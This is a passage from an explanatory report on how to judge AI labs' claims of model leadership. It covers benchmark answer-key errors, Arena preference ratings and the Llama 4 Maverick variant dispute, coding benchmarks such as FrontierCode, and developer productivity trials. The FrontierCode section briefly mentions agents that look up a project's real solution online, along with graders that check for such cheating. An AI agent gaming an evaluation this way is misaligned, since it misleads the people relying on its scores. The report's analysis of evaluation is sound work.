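| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4 | 48.2 | 19.0 | 48.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0 | 46.8 | 20.0 | 50.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4 | 43.3 | 14.4 | 52.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0 | 38.8 | 14.2 | 48.2 |
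| Qwen3-Max | 30.0 | 38.2 | 14.2 | 48.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 24.9 | 36.4 | 7.9 | 47.5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19.9 | 29.0 | 8.3 | 43.1 |

(The last two columns include only questions whose wording or answer changed.)

The errors had lowered every model's score by 8 to 12 points but hardly changed the ranking. Gemini 3 Pro still led on this exam after the correction, but a claim based on its original score about the share of expert questions it could answer would have been too low. The ranking changed more on the revised questions alone, where GPT-5.2 rose from third to first.

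Alibaba makes the Qwen models, but Qwen3-Max gained no more than most of its rivals. The researchers' use of AI models to help find and repair errors is a more serious concern. Human experts made the final decisions, but if the models' answers influenced the experts, some of the gain would reflect agreement among models instead of better questions.

The exam's makers have also been revising it. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* describes HLE-Rolling, a version that incorporates corrections from outside experts, most recently in September 2026. Artificial Analysis adopted HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions, for its index in October. Half of these questions test reasoning and half test knowledge. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 78% on the reasoning half, so Opus's overall lead of 4 points came entirely from the knowledge half, where it scored 58% to Astra's 50%. It would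 be worth having outside experts check the answers to those 500 knowledge questions before anyone relies on that lead.

### A review of 445 benchmarks

A benchmark may measure the wrong thing even if its answer key has no errors. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examined 445 benchmarks for this problem, all from papers at leading AI conferences between 2018 and 2024. Twenty-nine experts recorded each paper's definition of the ability being tested, its choice of questions, its scoring method and its interpretation of the results.

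Most of the papers (78.2%) defined the ability being tested, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. Researchers disagree, for example, about what "harmlessness" means. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. At least partly for convenience, 27.0% reused existing material, which can distort results. For example, problems from a mathematics competition that bans calculators use numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic easy, so they are a poor guide to how a model handles harder arithmetic.

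Only 53.4% of the papers gave any evidence that their benchmark measured what it was supposed to, and only 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty when comparing models. The first figure may be an overestimate, because it includes papers that merely suggested their design better captured what users want.

These findings cover only what researchers reported, and a benchmark can be valid even if its paper never argues that it is. When two of the experts reviewed the same paper, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, and its coverage ends before most of the tests in current announcements existed. The findings are a good reason to ask for evidence of validity, but they can't show whether a particular new test has any.

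Bean and colleagues illustrate their advice with GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that they consider a generally valid test of the subject. But models did significantly worse on new questions of the same kind, which suggests that contamination had raised their scores. They recommend that benchmark makers check for contamination and hold back some questions from the start.

### Private, new and retired tests

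Evaluators have begun to follow that advice. Artificial Analysis now bases 60% of its Intelligence Index on tests with private questions or answers. A private test set is the most direct protection against memorization. This protection is very important for launch claims because developers have a strong incentive to do well on any test whose scores customers will see.

Outsiders can't inspect a test's questions when they are kept private. Researchers at FutureHouse and Alibaba could find errors in Humanity's Last Exam because anyone can download it. Most of FrontierMath's problems are private, and Epoch AI corrected the benchmark's many errors only about a year and a half after announcing it. A developer that loses points because a private answer key is wrong may never learn why.

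If the owner of a private test publishes a sample of the questions, outsiders can check the sample for mistakes. They can also use it to estimate how common mistakes are in the rest, as long as the owner wrote and reviewed both parts in the same way. When Artificial Analysis updated its test of factual knowledge, it published a subset, which it adjusted so that models performed about the same on the public and private questions.

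Evaluators can also look for memorization by comparing a model's scores on public and private questions. Humanity's Last Exam has a private set for this purpose, but Scale Labs does not report models' scores on it. Some of the private questions have now gone into HLE-Rolling to replace easier ones.

The second remedy is to write new questions. According to Epoch AI, Datacurve did this for DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 original coding tasks. Its hand-written graders check what the code does rather than how it is written. Datacurve never submitted the solutions to the public projects, so they are less likely to end up in training data.

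Writing original tasks takes expert time, so tests built from them tend to be small. For a model that passes half the tasks, the standard error is about 4.7 points on 113 tasks and 1.8 points on SWE-bench Pro's 731. The smaller test is still the better choice if a quarter or more of the larger one is broken, because extra tasks don't correct faulty grading. But the smaller test can't confirm a lead of 2 or 3 points. New questions also become outdated. Baack and colleagues note that most popular benchmarks never change after publication, and that regular updates take extra work and require evaluators to rerun older models to keep scores comparable.

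The third remedy is to retire a test once models have memorized it or come close to its ceiling. This removes a misleading number from launch tables, but it also interrupts the record of progress and forces everyone to rely on a less familiar test. OpenAI's move from SWE-bench Verified to SWE-bench Pro shows the danger of choosing a replacement before anyone has audited it.

A private test is usually better evidence than a public one for checking a new launch claim, provided its owner has independent experts review a random sample of the questions and publishes the error rate. The owner could release all the questions when it retires the test. Outsiders could then check the old claims, although most customers would have moved on to newer models by then.

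## Blind votes between two answers

A preference leaderboard ranks models by people's choices between two answers to the same prompt. It has no answer key, so it avoids the kind of answer-key faults that auditors found in Humanity's Last Exam. The best-known one, Arena, began in May 2023 as Chatbot Arena and was later renamed LMArena. A user writes any prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models side by side, and votes for the better answer or declares a tie. By May 2025, Arena had collected over 3 million votes on more than 400 models (LMArena, 2025).

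Hiding the models' names keeps people from voting for a favorite company, and a steady supply of new prompts makes it harder for developers to train on the test. Users can also ask for things that have no single correct answer, such as a wedding toast.

Developers benefit from a high rank on Arena. TechCrunch's *The leaderboard "you can't game," funded by the companies it ranks* describes Arena as the "de facto public leaderboard" for leading models, one that influences funding and launches. Arena grew out of a UC Berkeley research project and reached a $1.7 billion valuation in seven months. It earns money by selling evaluations to businesses and to the AI developers it ranks.

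### From votes to ratings

Arena can't rank models just by how often they win, because some face stronger opponents than others. It uses the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that statisticians also apply to sports and games. Each AI model gets a strength π, which is a positive number, and the chance that A beats B is:

P(A beats B) = π_A / (π_A + π_B)

If A is one and a half times as strong as B, it wins 1.5 / 2.5, or 60%, of their battles. If B is also one and a half times as strong as C, then A is 2.25 times as strong as C and should beat it 69% of the time, even if voters have never compared the two. Arena's software estimates the strengths that best fit all the votes.

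The leaderboard shows these strengths as ratings on the Elo scale, which comes from chess. On this scale, a model that is ten times as strong as another has a rating 400 points higher:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating B − rating A) / 400))

| Rating gap | Higher-rated model's share of wins |
|---|---|
| 7 points | 51.0% |
| 20 points | 52.9% |
| 50 points | 57.1% |
| 100 points | 64.0% |
| 200 points | 76.0% |
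| 400 points | 90.9% |

A model with a 20-point lead would therefore win about 53 of 100 battles, leaving ties aside, where an equal model would win 50.

### The top of the table in November 2026

*AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary from the Chinese technology site ITHome (IT之家), lists these results from Arena's general table for November 23–29. The last column follows from the formula.

| Rank | Model | Rating | Votes | Carbon's expected share of wins against it |
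|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 1527 ±10 | 4,255 | – |
| 2 | Gemini 4 Argon | 1520 ±5 | 28,856 | 51.0% |
| 5 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 1507 ±6 | 18,959 | 52.9% |
| 7 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 1503 ±3 | 84,109 | 53.4% |
| 8 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 1502 ±8 | 5,842 | 53.6% |
| 10 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 1501 ±4 | 64,030 | 53.7% |

Carbon's 7-point lead over Argon could easily be luck, because it is smaller than their combined margin of error, which is √(10² + 5²), or about 11 points, if the errors are independent. Carbon's 25-point lead over Fable 5.2 is probably not luck, because it is larger than their combined margin of about 13 points. But a 25-point lead means voters would choose Carbon's answer only about 54 times in 100.

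Fable 5.2 had the highest score on the Intelligence Index that month, but Arena's voters rated it level with Opus 4.6, a much older Claude model. No OpenAI model was in the top ten. One likely reason is that many everyday prompts are too easy to reveal differences between strong models.

The gaps are wider in Arena's table for web development. Fable 5.2 leads with 1822 points, 61 more than GPT-6.2 Astra, so Fable 5.2 would be expected to win about 59% of their battles. GPT-6.2 Astra is 3 points below the older GPT-6 Astra, well within the margin of error. This fits Artificial Analysis's finding that the new version was no better at coding.

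Ratings can change in the weeks after a launch. The previous week's edition of IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 had just lost 14 points in the web development table, where its margin of error was 16 points.

With gaps this small, a few votes can decide the order. Fable 5.2 is one point behind Opus 4.6 in the general table. Over 4,000 direct battles, a one-point lead would be about 2,006 wins against 1,994, and removing 13 of the leader's wins would reverse it. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model* (2025) presents a way to check a whole leaderboard for this weakness. A top ten is "robust" at the 0.1% level, for example, if removing any 0.1% of the votes leaves the same models in it. Trying every combination of votes would take far too long, so the researchers estimate which ones matter most, remove those and recalculate the ranking. They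 found that removing a handful can be enough to change the top ranks. A few careless or dishonest voters could also change a ranking this sensitive, though the votes the researchers remove aren't necessarily mistaken.

### Llama 4 Maverick

The best-known dispute over an Arena score began on April 5, 2025, when Meta released its open-weight model Llama 4 Maverick. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) claimed a "best-in-class performance to cost ratio" for Maverick and cited an Arena score of 1417 for "an experimental chat version". That version ranked second, slightly behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

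Testers soon noticed that the model on Arena was not the one they could download. According to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, the model's name described it as optimized for conversation. Arena published more than 2,000 of the model's head-to-head comparisons for the public to review. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces, Arena said Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customized the model for human preference.

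*Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (The Decoder, 2025) reports that the answers in these battles were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. In an extreme example from Surge AI, a company that sells training data, the experimental Maverick replied to a request for the time with bullet points, bold text and emojis but did not give the time.

Arena then tested the version that Meta had released, which ranked 32nd on April 12. Digital Watch's *Benchmark backlash hits Meta’s Maverick model* notes that it placed behind older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Many models had nearly equal ratings, so the fall of 30 places makes the difference look larger than it was. Still, the released version scored far below the score Meta had advertised.

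Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, denied that the company had trained its models on test questions. He attributed reports of uneven quality to early problems with the software other companies used to run the models. Such problems may have hurt the released version, but Meta's announcement shows that the version on Arena was different. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*.

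Arena promised to tighten its rules. Its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), lets a developer publish a score shortly before a model's general release, but only if the developer confirms in writing that the tested and public versions are identical. If they differ, Arena removes the model until it can test the public version. It also removes a model that doesn't become public within two weeks of its score.

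### Private tests before a launch

Meta had tried many versions before it chose one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports 27 private variants from Meta in the weeks before Llama 4 and 10 from Google. The researchers collected battles from Arena in early 2025 and asked the unnamed models who had made them. The counts are approximate because a model can misidentify its maker. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on Arena.

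The method Singh and colleagues used shows that Arena's anonymity is imperfect. They also cite research in which dishonest voters could identify a model from its answers and vote for it. Arena tries to prevent this with bot protection, limits on votes from each internet address and other checks.

A developer that tested several variants could publish the score of the one it released and keep the others secret. The highest of 27 ratings will usually be too high. Singh and colleagues tested this by submitting two identical copies of a Cohere model. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four other models ranked between them.

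Arena's *Our response* correctly points out that the two copies' confidence intervals overlap, so the gap is ordinary statistical noise. But a developer that can publish the higher score benefits from that noise.

The two sides disagree more about how much a developer can gain. Singh and colleagues simulated variants with an average rating of 1200. They put the gain at about 50 points for 20 variants in one passage of their paper and at about 100 points for 10 variants in another. Arena replied that the result depends entirely on how much the researchers assumed the ratings would vary. In Arena's simulation, which started from real votes, a developer gained about 11 points by testing 50 variants with 3,000 votes each.

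The November table supports Arena's figure, at least for identical models. Carbon's margin of error of 10 points corresponds to a standard error of about 5. The highest-scoring of 50 equally good models would, on average, score 2.25 standard errors too high, or about 11 points. But the scores in the table are so close that 11 points would lift Fable 5.2 from eighth place to third.

Arena adds that this advantage disappears as new users vote. But Carbon's vote total did not grow between the two November tables, so any luck in its first-place rating was still there a week later.

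In practice, a developer's variants differ. Two versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1059 and 1097. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note with Arena's objections to the simulation, treats gains from such differences as legitimate, on the grounds that a benchmark should help developers find their best model. This defense is fair if the votes measure what customers need. But a developer that picks from 27 variants by their Arena scores will get the one that Arena's voters like best, which in Maverick's case was a model that used a lot of emojis.

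Willison was disappointed that Arena's first replies didn't address selective publication. He argued that the hidden scores would also help outsiders judge how good a company is at building useful models. Under the 2026 policy, developers may still test several variants, see the results privately and withdraw a model. Arena marks the score of a model it tested before release as preliminary until enough new votes come in. The new votes reduce the effect of luck, but readers still can't find out how many variants the developer rejected.

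### Who gets the prompts

Developers also receive data from these battles, which they can use to prepare for later ones. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. Arena objected to the paper's figure of about 9% for open-source models and put the share of open models at 40.9%. Much of this disagreement is about definitions, because the paper counts fully open models (8.9%) separately from open-weight ones. Together they make up 38.6%.

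To see whether Arena data helps, the researchers trained three copies of a small model on different mixtures of data. The copy trained without Arena data beat Llama 3.1 8B on 23.5% of 500 difficult prompts from Arena users. The copy trained with 30% Arena data won 42.7% of the time, and the one with 70% won 49.9%. Scores on MMLU, the academic test, did not improve, so the Arena data had made the model better at Arena's kind of prompt without adding to its general knowledge.

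Arena replied that a model had judged the answers in this experiment, so it doesn't show what would happen with human votes. The experiment probably overstates how precisely anyone can predict the gain on the live leaderboard. A gain is still plausible, because 7.3% of Arena's prompts from December 2024 appeared again, word for word, in January.

A change in the prompts can also make old ratings misleading. The Bradley-Terry model assumes that conditions stay the same, but the share of Russian prompts rose from 1% in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. If Arena retires a model that is good at Russian before such a shift, the model's rating will stay too low. Singh and colleagues found that Arena had quietly stopped showing 205 of 243 models. Arena now publishes a list of the models it has retired.

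### Adjusting for style

Arena has a setting called style control, which is meant to remove the effect of an answer's presentation from the ratings. It adds differences between the two answers in features such as length and formatting to the Bradley-Terry calculation, which then estimates separately how much voters favor those features and how much they favor each model.

If doubling an answer's length helps as much as 30 extra rating points, a model rated 1420 whose answers are usually twice as long as its rivals' would fall to about 1390 after a correction for length. A rival rated 1400 with answers of ordinary length would overtake it.

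With style control on, the experimental Maverick fell from second place to fifth. The version that Meta released ranked 32nd, so length and formatting probably explain only part of the difference between the two. Meta's tuning may also have changed the model's tone, but flattery and unjustified confidence are harder for a program to count than words and bullet points. If voters prefer an answer that compliments them on their question, adjusting for length won't remove that advantage.

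The adjustment can also overcorrect. A longer answer about combining two medicines may be better because it includes a warning. Style control adjusts for that answer's length just as it would for an equally long answer that repeats itself.

### What a voter can judge

Surge AI reviewed 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. In one battle, about The Wizard of Oz, the winning answer included a made-up line from Dorothy. Surge AI sells human feedback to AI developers, so it has a reason to criticize votes from unpaid users, and disagreeing with a vote doesn't prove the voter was wrong. But the example shows that a false answer can win, since Arena doesn't require users to check facts before they vote, and people often ask a question because they don't know the answer.

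*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) concludes that preference leaderboards measure how persuasive answers are to typical users with typical questions. Arena's users are not typical of every customer. Singh and colleagues say these users are disproportionately developers, and cite a sample of 33,000 conversations with dozens of questions about Star Trek and none about Chaucer. In 2025, Arena also limited prompts to 12,000 characters, which ruled out many long contracts and reports.

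Arena's newer table for agents relies less on first impressions. Besides an overall score, it reports whether users confirmed that a task succeeded and how easily they could steer the model. Fable 5.2 led in late November with 27.4% to Opus 5.5's 19.1%, a gap well outside the margins of error. These results are better evidence about finished work than a choice between two answers, although users may also confirm a task that contains a hidden mistake.

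A user's preference is close to what matters in a wedding toast, even if a trained writer would choose differently. But a developer whose model answers questions about drug doses needs evidence from someone who knows the correct answers, however many votes the model has won.

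## Evidence for leadership in coding

Maintainers, the programmers who decide which changes go into a project, are best placed to judge a model's code. Most coding benchmarks rely on automated tests instead, but a change can pass every test and still be hard to read, repeat code the project already has, or break something the tests don't cover.

### Code that passes and code that maintainers accept

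In March 2026, METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, published a study of how often maintainers would accept AI-written code. It took solutions to SWE-bench Verified tasks from five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. It then recruited four maintainers from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three of the benchmark's 12 projects. They reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests (proposed code changes) and decided whether to merge each one or ask for revisions. METR did not tell them whether a person or a model had written the code.

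Maintainers may disagree about the same code, so METR also had them review 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, and METR divided each model's merge rate by this baseline.

METR's averages imply that the models passed the automated tests on about 57.6% of tasks and that maintainers would have merged their work on about 22.7%. Dividing by 0.68 raises the second figure to 33.4%, leaving a gap of 24.2 points (standard error 2.7). METR concludes that, even after this adjustment, maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes that pass the tests. Some of the rejected changes had only stylistic faults, but others broke other code or did not fix the reported problem.

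Maintainers and tests can also rank models differently, which matters more for a claim to lead. METR estimated each model's "time horizon", the length of task (measured by how long a person would need) at which the model succeeds half the time:

| Model | Time horizon, automated tests | Time horizon, maintainers' decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
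| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

GPT-5 ranked second by test results but tied for last by the maintainers' decisions. These estimates are rough because the benchmark's tasks cover a narrow range of lengths, and the small differences in the last column may be noise. But METR also found GPT-5 substantially weaker than Anthropic's models on code quality, which test scores would not have shown.

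The 24-point gap may not apply to current models, since the study includes none released after 2025. The models also had only one attempt at each task, whereas a human contributor would usually read the maintainer's comments and try again. METR expects that better prompting could fix many of the quality problems, and it does not claim the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. The review was also somewhat artificial, because the maintainers could not run their projects' usual automated checks and may have recognized some of the old human-written changes. METR told them to ignore missing tests, which helped the models.

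### How far to trust a merge

A maintainer's approval does not prove that code works. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined changes in which coding agents tried to make software faster. Of 30 that maintainers had merged, nine produced no significant gain or made the software slower. Nearly half changed the software's behavior on inputs that their own tests did not cover.

Maintainers may also judge code by its author. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) asked reviewers how willing they would be to accept, without further explanation, changes that had passed a project's automated checks. For refactoring (reorganizing code without changing what it does), 146 respondents rated AI-written changes lower than human-written ones, and 21 rated them higher. If reviewers know which model wrote a change, they could favor one company's models in the same way.

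For similar reasons, a coding agent's merge rate on public projects is poor evidence of its quality. Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful*, analyzed 40,214 pull requests and found that the submitter's characteristics had the most influence on whether maintainers merged a change. An agent popular with experienced contributors could have a higher merge rate than a better agent that beginners use.

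### FrontierCode

Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, designed FrontierCode to measure whether a maintainer would merge a model's work. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the first version, which had 150 tasks from 36 open-source projects. The projects' maintainers wrote the tasks and grading criteria, and spent more than 40 hours on each task.

Each criterion is either a blocker, which would stop a maintainer from merging the change, or a non-blocker, such as a minor point of style. Besides running ordinary tests, the grading system checks that a change touches only the code it needs to. It also runs the model's own tests on the original, broken code, where they should fail. This catches tests that pass even without the fix, which *Merged, Not Measured* found in most of the merged fixes it examined. When a correct solution uses an unexpected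 function name, a language model adapts the tests to fit it, which addresses one of the main faults in the SWE-bench family.

One task requires the model to add a function for printing warnings and use it throughout the project. Claude Opus 4.8 used it for the first line of a long warning but printed the remaining lines the old way. The program's output was the same, but the two methods would give different results if a programmer later changed where warnings go. The maintainer had made this a blocker, so Opus received zero. That is a reasonable standard for a finished change, though in a real project the maintainer could leave a comment and Opus might fix the problem in a minute. FrontierCode therefore addresses METR's criticism of automated tests but still gives models no credit for being able to respond to feedback.

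The current version, FrontierCode 2.0, has 132 private tasks. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology* explains that an attempt scores zero if it fails any blocker and between 70% and 100% if it passes them all. It also scores zero if the agent looked up the project's real solution online.

This scoring rule makes small leads hard to interpret. Claude Opus 5.5's score of 46% in October could mean that it passed all the blockers in anywhere from 46% of attempts (with perfect marks on each) to 66% (with the minimum mark of 70% on each). For GPT-6 Astra's 42%, the range is 42% to 60%. If Opus passed in 48% of attempts with an average mark of 96%, and Astra in 55% with an average of 76%, Opus would have the higher score even though more of Astra's changes would be ready to merge. Cognition reported pass rates as well as scores for the first version, and a developer that cites FrontierCode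 should give both.

Maintainers wrote FrontierCode's grading rules, but programs and a model grader apply them, and no maintainer reads the graded changes. Cognition says the benchmark makes 81% fewer errors than SWE-bench Pro, but it uses that figure for false passes in one place and for all misclassifications in another. A stronger check would repeat METR's experiment by giving maintainers a sample of graded changes without the scores, then publishing how often they agree with the grader. The choice of grader also needs checking because Artificial Analysis uses OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna to apply the quality criteria and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to judge suspected cheating, and both companies have models in the ranking.

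Cognition has a commercial interest in the results because it trains its own coding models and also runs Claude models inside Devin. Silas Alberti of Cognition, one of FrontierCode's creators, appears in Anthropic's promotional article *Working at the frontier* (2026), where he calls Claude Fable 5 the first model he would trust to run overnight. None of this shows that the benchmark favors anyone, but outsiders can't check because the tasks are private.

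Artificial Analysis runs FrontierCode itself, which checks Cognition's scores but not its choice of tasks, because both use the same tasks. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* republishes scores from Cognition's leaderboard, so matching scores on the Epoch AI and Cognition sites come from a single measurement.

### Ranking a model or an agent

A coding score measures a model and its harness together. Artificial Analysis writes in the methodology for its Coding Agent Index that each row "is an agent variant, not a model". For example, OpenAI's models run in Codex, and each effort setting gets its own row.

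The effect of the harness depends on the model, and a simple harness does not lower every model's score. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* reports that OpenAI's models scored higher in Codex than in a plain command-line harness, by 25% for GPT-5 and 4% for the later GPT-5.4. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 56.7% in the plain harness, slightly more than the 53.4% Anthropic had reported.

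*Does your harness matter more than your model?*, from the Belgian research center imec, found a smaller effect. Engineers ran two open-weight models in Codex, Claude Code and a harness called Pi, on 64 tasks from SWE-bench Pro. The six combinations each solved between 28 and 33 tasks. With so few tasks, each score has a standard error of about 6 percentage points, so the test could have missed a fairly large effect. The difference in cost was clearer. Running GLM-5.3-Flash on all 64 tasks cost $22.80 in Codex and about $45 in each of the other two harnesses.

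These results matter for the wording of a claim. Suppose two models get these invented scores:

| | Its maker's own harness | A shared harness |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 62% | 51% |
| Model B | 58% | 55% |

If these differences are too large to be luck, A's maker can claim to have the better coding agent but not the better model for coding. A programmer who uses the makers' own tools would do better with A, while a company that builds its own harness may do better with B. To separate the two claims, an evaluator has to move models between harnesses. Over the summer, Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarks de agentes de programación* did something close to this by comparing Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code, Cursor and OpenCode. This shows how much one model's score depends on its harness, but ranking models would require testing several of them in each harness.

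The Coding Agent Index also combines different kinds of work, giving equal weight to FrontierCode, Terminal-Bench 4.1 and SWE-Atlas-QnA-AA, a test of questions about how existing code works. GPT-6.2 Sol's 14-point drop on SWE-Atlas-QnA-AA alone would have lowered its index score by 4.7 points. Artificial Analysis reported that the index score fell by only 3 points, so Sol must have gained about 5 points in total on the other two tests. GPT-6.2 Sol may therefore be slightly better than its predecessor for customers who want a model to write code rather than explain it. The index has had eight versions since May, so a claim to lead it should name the version.

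Some coding work takes much longer than the tasks in the index. Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)* describes a benchmark of 34 projects, such as rewriting the version-control program git in another programming language, each with a 20-hour limit. Epoch AI also runs MirrorCode, in which a model must rebuild whole programs and may spend up to seven days on an attempt. Tests like these are closer to what developers now advertise, but they are so expensive that they contain few tasks.

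Other tests are narrower and may be more useful to a particular programmer. Epoch AI reports that CursorBench takes its tasks from real sessions in the coding tool Cursor, although Cursor's maker runs the test itself. Ruby on Rails (2026), the project behind a popular system for building websites, runs each model three times on 21 tasks. In September, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 both succeeded in 58 of 63 runs, but Fable cost $75 and Opus $120. In an August report, Ruby on Rails (2026) noted that pass rates can't show which model programmers prefer to work with, and it has started to report more subjective impressions too.

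### Trials with working programmers

A field trial can measure whether AI helps programmers do their own work. METR ran one between February and June 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers listed 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly assigned each task to be done with or without AI. The developers had expected AI to speed them up, but tasks took 19% longer with it (95% confidence interval: 2% to 39% longer). Fortune reported that the result surprised the researchers as well.

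That result is now mainly of historical interest because the tools have changed so much. METR (2026) started a larger trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. With AI, tasks took 18% less time for the ten developers who had taken part in the first trial (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less time for the 47 new participants (interval from 15% less to 9% more). Neither result is statistically significant, and METR thinks the true benefit was probably larger.

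METR's main reason is that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably added to the refusals. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they kept some tasks out of the trial because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

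Leaving out a few tasks can change a trial's result a lot. Suppose a developer has eight tasks that each take 5 hours without AI and 4.5 hours with it, and two that each take 20 hours without AI and 2 hours with it. AI cuts the total from 80 hours to 40, a saving of 50%. If the developer withholds the two long tasks, the measured saving is only 10%.

Other problems affected the tasks developers did submit. Developers were less likely to finish tasks they were assigned to do without AI, and one finished none of them. Some also worked on something else while an agent ran, which made it hard to tell how long a task had taken. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* reanalyzes the data and finds a speedup of about 6% overall and between 5% and 25% in different circumstances, but the reanalysis can't include tasks that developers never submitted.

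Developers' own estimates are much higher. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, and median estimates of how much AI increased the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of value, perhaps because they knew about the first trial, in which developers' impressions had been wrong.

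Companies can also study their employees' output without forbidding anyone to use AI. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) used records from tens of thousands of Microsoft engineers between January and April 2026. It estimates that engineers who adopted Claude Code or GitHub's Copilot CLI merged about 24% more pull requests than they would have otherwise. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) cites a similar, older result of 26% more completed tasks in three field experiments with 4,867 developers. The agreement is partly a coincidence, because the earlier experiments studied simpler tools, while Microsoft's engineers already had an AI assistant in their code editors.

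The engineers at Microsoft chose whether to adopt the tools, so the estimate depends on how well the researchers accounted for differences between adopters and non-adopters. Merged pull requests are also an imperfect measure of value, as the researchers acknowledge, because an engineer could split the same work into more of them.

In *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund (2026) reviewed studies of AI coding assistants and found 187 measures of productivity and related outcomes. A typical study used five. The studies reported benefits more often in developers' opinions than in objective measurements or statistical tests.

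Even a perfect trial of this kind could not show which model is best at coding, because it compares AI with no AI. If one trial finds that model A saves programmers 20% of their time and another finds that model B saves 25%, the difference may come from the programmers or their tasks. Murphy-Hill and colleagues compared two tools within Microsoft, but the company had given Claude Code to particular divisions and individuals, so a difference in output could reflect the kind of work they do.

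A trial that randomly assigned each task to one of two models would fix this. It would also avoid much of METR's selection problem, because developers would have AI for every task and so would have less reason to withhold any.

### A test that would support "best at coding"

An evaluator could test the claim for two leading models with about 620 new tasks. If the models have different outcomes on 20% of the tasks, this sample gives roughly an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 5 percentage points. The tasks should come from at least 60 projects, and the analysis should treat each project as a cluster, which may increase the number of tasks needed.

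Maintainers would write the tasks from recent problems and keep them private until the test was over. The tasks should cover several programming languages and include bug fixes, new features, refactoring, performance improvements, and code review. Before running any model, the evaluator would publish the weight of each kind of work, based on how programmers spend their time.

Each model would run in its maker's harness, its rival's and an independent one. All runs would have the same limits on time and money, such as two hours and $20 per task. Another round at $2 per task would show whether the ranking changes for customers with smaller budgets. The evaluator would set the spending limit in dollars because models use very different numbers of tokens for the same work.

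Automated tests would catch obvious failures, and maintainers would then review the changes without knowing which model wrote them. Human-written changes would provide a baseline, as in METR's study. Unlike in that study, the maintainers could run their usual checks, and each model would get one chance to revise its work in response to their comments. For tasks with nothing to merge, such as reviewing someone else's code, maintainers would mark whether the answer was correct and complete.

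This would be expensive but affordable for a large AI company. Two models in three harnesses would produce 3,720 changes in the main round. If two maintainers each spent 20 minutes on every change, the work would take 2,480 hours and cost $372,000 at the $150 an hour that METR paid in its first trial. Reviewing the revised versions would add to the cost, but the evaluator could save money by sending maintainers only the changes that pass the tests, plus a random sample of the failures to check whether the tests are too strict.

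The evaluator would compare the two models task by task. To support the claim "best model for coding", one model should have a statistically significant lead under the published weights and be ahead in all three harnesses. If it leads only in its maker's harness, the maker can claim to have the better coding agent. If it leads on bug fixes but trails on new features, the claim should be limited to bug fixes. To call its model the best in the world, a developer would also have to compare it with every other serious rival and correct for the extra comparisons.

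Defects take longer to appear. To measure them, a large software company could randomly assign incoming tasks to the two models, have its engineers review and merge the work as usual, and count how many merged changes they had to undo or repair within six months. If 5% of one model's changes and 8% of the other's had to be undone or repaired, the company would need about 1,050 merged changes from each model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The company should also report how many changes its engineers rejected, because a model whose worst work never gets merged might otherwise look more reliable than it is.

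By the time those results came in, both models would probably have newer versions. Evaluators could still use the defect rates to check whether the code maintainers preferred in the blind review also caused fewer problems later. If it did, they could rely more on blind review for the next model.

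## Evidence for leadership in writing

Nobody can test a eulogy by running it, as a programmer can with code, or mark it against an answer key. Two good eulogies for the same woman may have hardly a sentence in common, and her sister may love the one that her colleagues find embarrassing.

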